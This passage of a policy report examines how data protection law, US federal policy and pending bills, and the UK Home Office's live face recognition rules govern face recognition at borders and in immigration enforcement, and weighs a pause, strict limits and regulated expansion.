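The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national assessment bodies. That is a reasonable excuse for delaying certification but a weaker one for delaying tests by group, because the ISO standard for measuring group differences has existed since 2024.

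### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers the one-to-one checks that the AI Act leaves out. Under its preamble, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that identify or verify a person, as face recognition does. An agency then needs a specific legal ground for using it. If the processing is likely to create a high risk, the agency must first carry out an impact assessment and, if it cannot reduce the risk, consult the regulator.

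The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Most border checks fall outside that rule because an officer reviews each failed match. A separate directive covers police searches of face data for criminal investigations and allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary.

This law deals with unnecessary collection, long storage and reuse of personal data better than it deals with errors. It requires data to be accurate but sets no maximum false match rate.

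It has also produced penalties. In 2024 Greece's data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000, mainly over poor impact assessments for camera surveillance and fingerprint entry systems at asylum camps. In September 2025 Italy's regulator halted face boarding at Milan's Linate airport because of how the airport stored passengers' templates. Two months later Spain's regulator fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million for using face recognition without an adequate impact assessment, and Aena said it would appeal. None of these cases concerned a passport gate, and the two about faces involved airport operators, not border police. But they show that a regulator can stop a system because of its design, before anyone proves harm to a passenger.

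In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The legal duty behind the ruling applies to British public bodies generally, including the Home Office.

### Assessments and policy in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act for federal agencies. Its main controls are privacy assessments, White House instructions and departmental policy.

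In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and offer people a way to appeal. The office presumes that one-to-many face searches in public places are high-impact. But AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision, so an agency could argue that its system is exempt because an officer always decides. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements.

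Privacy assessments describe where data goes, so they deal more with confidentiality than with error, and they can lack detail. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a ten-page privacy document on how deputised local officers will photograph people and check their faces against federal records. Around 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme that would use the app. Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that the document gives a launch date of September 2025, which suggests that officers had the app months before the public learned about it. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project said the analysis "raises more questions than I think it answers".

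The most important departmental policy was the 2023 directive of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which required the tests by group that the department published in January 2025 and limited what officers could do with a match. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) quotes the directive's rule that a face identification may not be "the sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions". The letter calls this the "most recent, known" policy because DHS removed the directive from its website in early 2025, which does not prove that it was cancelled. The directive may still bind officers, but travellers cannot rely on it because DHS has not made its status clear.

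The rule matters most for searches away from the border. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration officers use in the street, draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. False matches are much harder to avoid in a search that large than in a single flight's gallery. Officers may use the app on anyone, whatever their citizenship or immigration status, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

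### Bills in Congress

The bills before Congress draw the line in different places.

H.R. 3782 would ban the federal government from using face recognition to verify identity. It would address every fault at once, including the loss of privacy, but would also end the airport checks. Officers would have to use fingerprints to meet the law that requires biometric entry and exit records, or go back to comparing faces by eye. The bill's definition, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes a system that "identifies and verifies", so it is arguable whether the ban covers software that only verifies. The service warns Congress more generally that loose definitions could restrict ordinary uses such as unlocking a phone.

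The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, from Senators Jeff Merkley and John Kennedy, is narrower. It would strengthen passengers' right to decline face scans at airport security and restrict what the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may store. These changes would address the poor signs and pressure passengers have reported at checkpoints. The bill would not change the checks Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs on people entering or leaving the country.

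Two other bills target immigration enforcement. Senator Edward Markey's ICE Out of Our Faces Act, introduced in February 2026, would bar Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and CBP from acquiring or using face recognition. Congressman Bennie Thompson's bill, introduced in January 2026, would confine Mobile Fortify to ports of entry and require officers to destroy citizens' photographs within 12 hours. Thompson's approach fits the evidence on accuracy better, because officers at a port of entry have a passport and often a passenger list to narrow the search, which they lack during a street stop.

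All these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Kimery (2026) reports in *Biometrics industry urges Congress to expand border screening* that the biometrics trade body IBIA, by contrast, is asking Congress for more biometric checks at land crossings, along with safeguards on the profiling of travellers.

US regulators have acted against a company, but not against a border agency. NIST cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose watchlist system produced thousands of false matches. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the chain for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The commission regulates businesses and has no such power over DHS, so opponents of the department's searches have to go to court, as Illinois and Chicago have done.

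### Live face recognition in UK immigration enforcement

The UK also checks faces away from the passport desk, using live face recognition to search for listed people in moving crowds. The Home Office's *Operation Centron DPIA* describes a system that photographs everyone who walks through a zone, using cameras mounted on vehicles or linked to laptops, and compares a template of each face with a watchlist. According to the Home Office's equality assessment, *EIA Facial Recognition*, data from people who do not match is deleted immediately. The assessment also acknowledges concerns about accuracy and bias.

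In February 2026 the Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) limited the searches to people who return in breach of a deportation order or are wanted on a warrant for immigration crimes. Version 2.3, published on 8 October, also covers administrative breaches of immigration law, which are not crimes. According to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), officials must justify each deployment and restrict the watchlist, and officers may not act on an automated alert alone. McConvey (2026) notes in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the rules also cover accuracy thresholds.

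The ban on acting on an alert alone addresses false matches, but it does little about wrong records. The3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, points to earlier errors in the Home Office's digital visa records. If such an error puts a lawful resident on the watchlist, the software can match the face correctly, the officer can confirm the match, and the stop is still wrong. Kaelynn Narita, the group's research and policy manager, wants the department to explain how it finds and corrects errors before it uses the data to target people. The Home Office did not answer when Computer Weekly asked it the same question.

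The only published results from a port come from a small trial at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. One camera scanned 2,038 faces from ten sailings against a watchlist of 1,942 people and raised no alerts, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). The false alert rate could be very low, but it could also be as high as about 1 in 680, since a system with that rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alerts among 2,038 people. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the Home Office would need to scan about 30,000 faces without a false alert, and as many again for each group it wanted to check. The trial also doesn't show that the system can find people on the watchlist, since nobody knows whether any of them passed the camera.

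Essex police made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans over 2024 and 2025, and police in London made 44 from 1.7 million scans between January and April 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). That is about one arrest per 19,000 scans in Essex and one per 39,000 in London. Scanning on this scale is easier to justify when it catches violent offenders than when it catches people who have overstayed a visa, which is why the October change matters. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the move from criminal to administrative breaches a difference in kind.

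Parliament has not passed a law specifically for these searches. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* relies on implied powers in immigration legislation. In November 2026 the government promised a law for law enforcement and other public bodies, with an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). A day later IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering immigration searches at transport hubs and public events.

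### Pause, limit or expand

Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, divides the common proposals for police face recognition in Britain into bans on its use in public places and moratoriums. Gikay instead favours requiring stricter authorisation for riskier uses and having an independent regulator supervise them. The same options exist for face recognition at borders.

The case for a moratorium is strongest where nobody has measured the errors and the people affected cannot easily undo them. Age estimation for asylum seekers and street searches of a billion images both meet these conditions. A pause would also shift the burden of proof to agencies, which hold nearly all the data and have little reason to publish it while their systems keep running. The case is much weaker for one-to-one passport checks. In one experiment, passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed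 someone else, so stopping the software would probably let more impostors through.

Under strict limits, a border agency could compare a traveller with her passport or search a single flight's gallery, but it could not use the photographs for street searches and would have to delete most of them after the trip. These limits would target the uses with the highest error rates and the least consent, and keep the ones that work best. Deleting photographs early would make the agency miss some people who return under a second identity. The limits have to be in a statute, because the Home Office widened its own policy from deportation orders and criminal warrants to administrative breaches in less than eight months, without a vote in Parliament.

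The case for regulated expansion is that agencies learn from use. Better cameras, new algorithms and larger samples have all reduced errors, and people who overstay or travel under false names do exploit crossings without biometric checks. A regulator with access to live data could also find faults that laboratory trials would miss. Regulated expansion works only if the regulator can stop a failing system and the duties apply while the system is growing. In the EU, the high-risk duties will reach the EES about five years after it began collecting faces. In Britain, immigration officers already have their October rules, while the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the watchdog as a body the government has yet to create.
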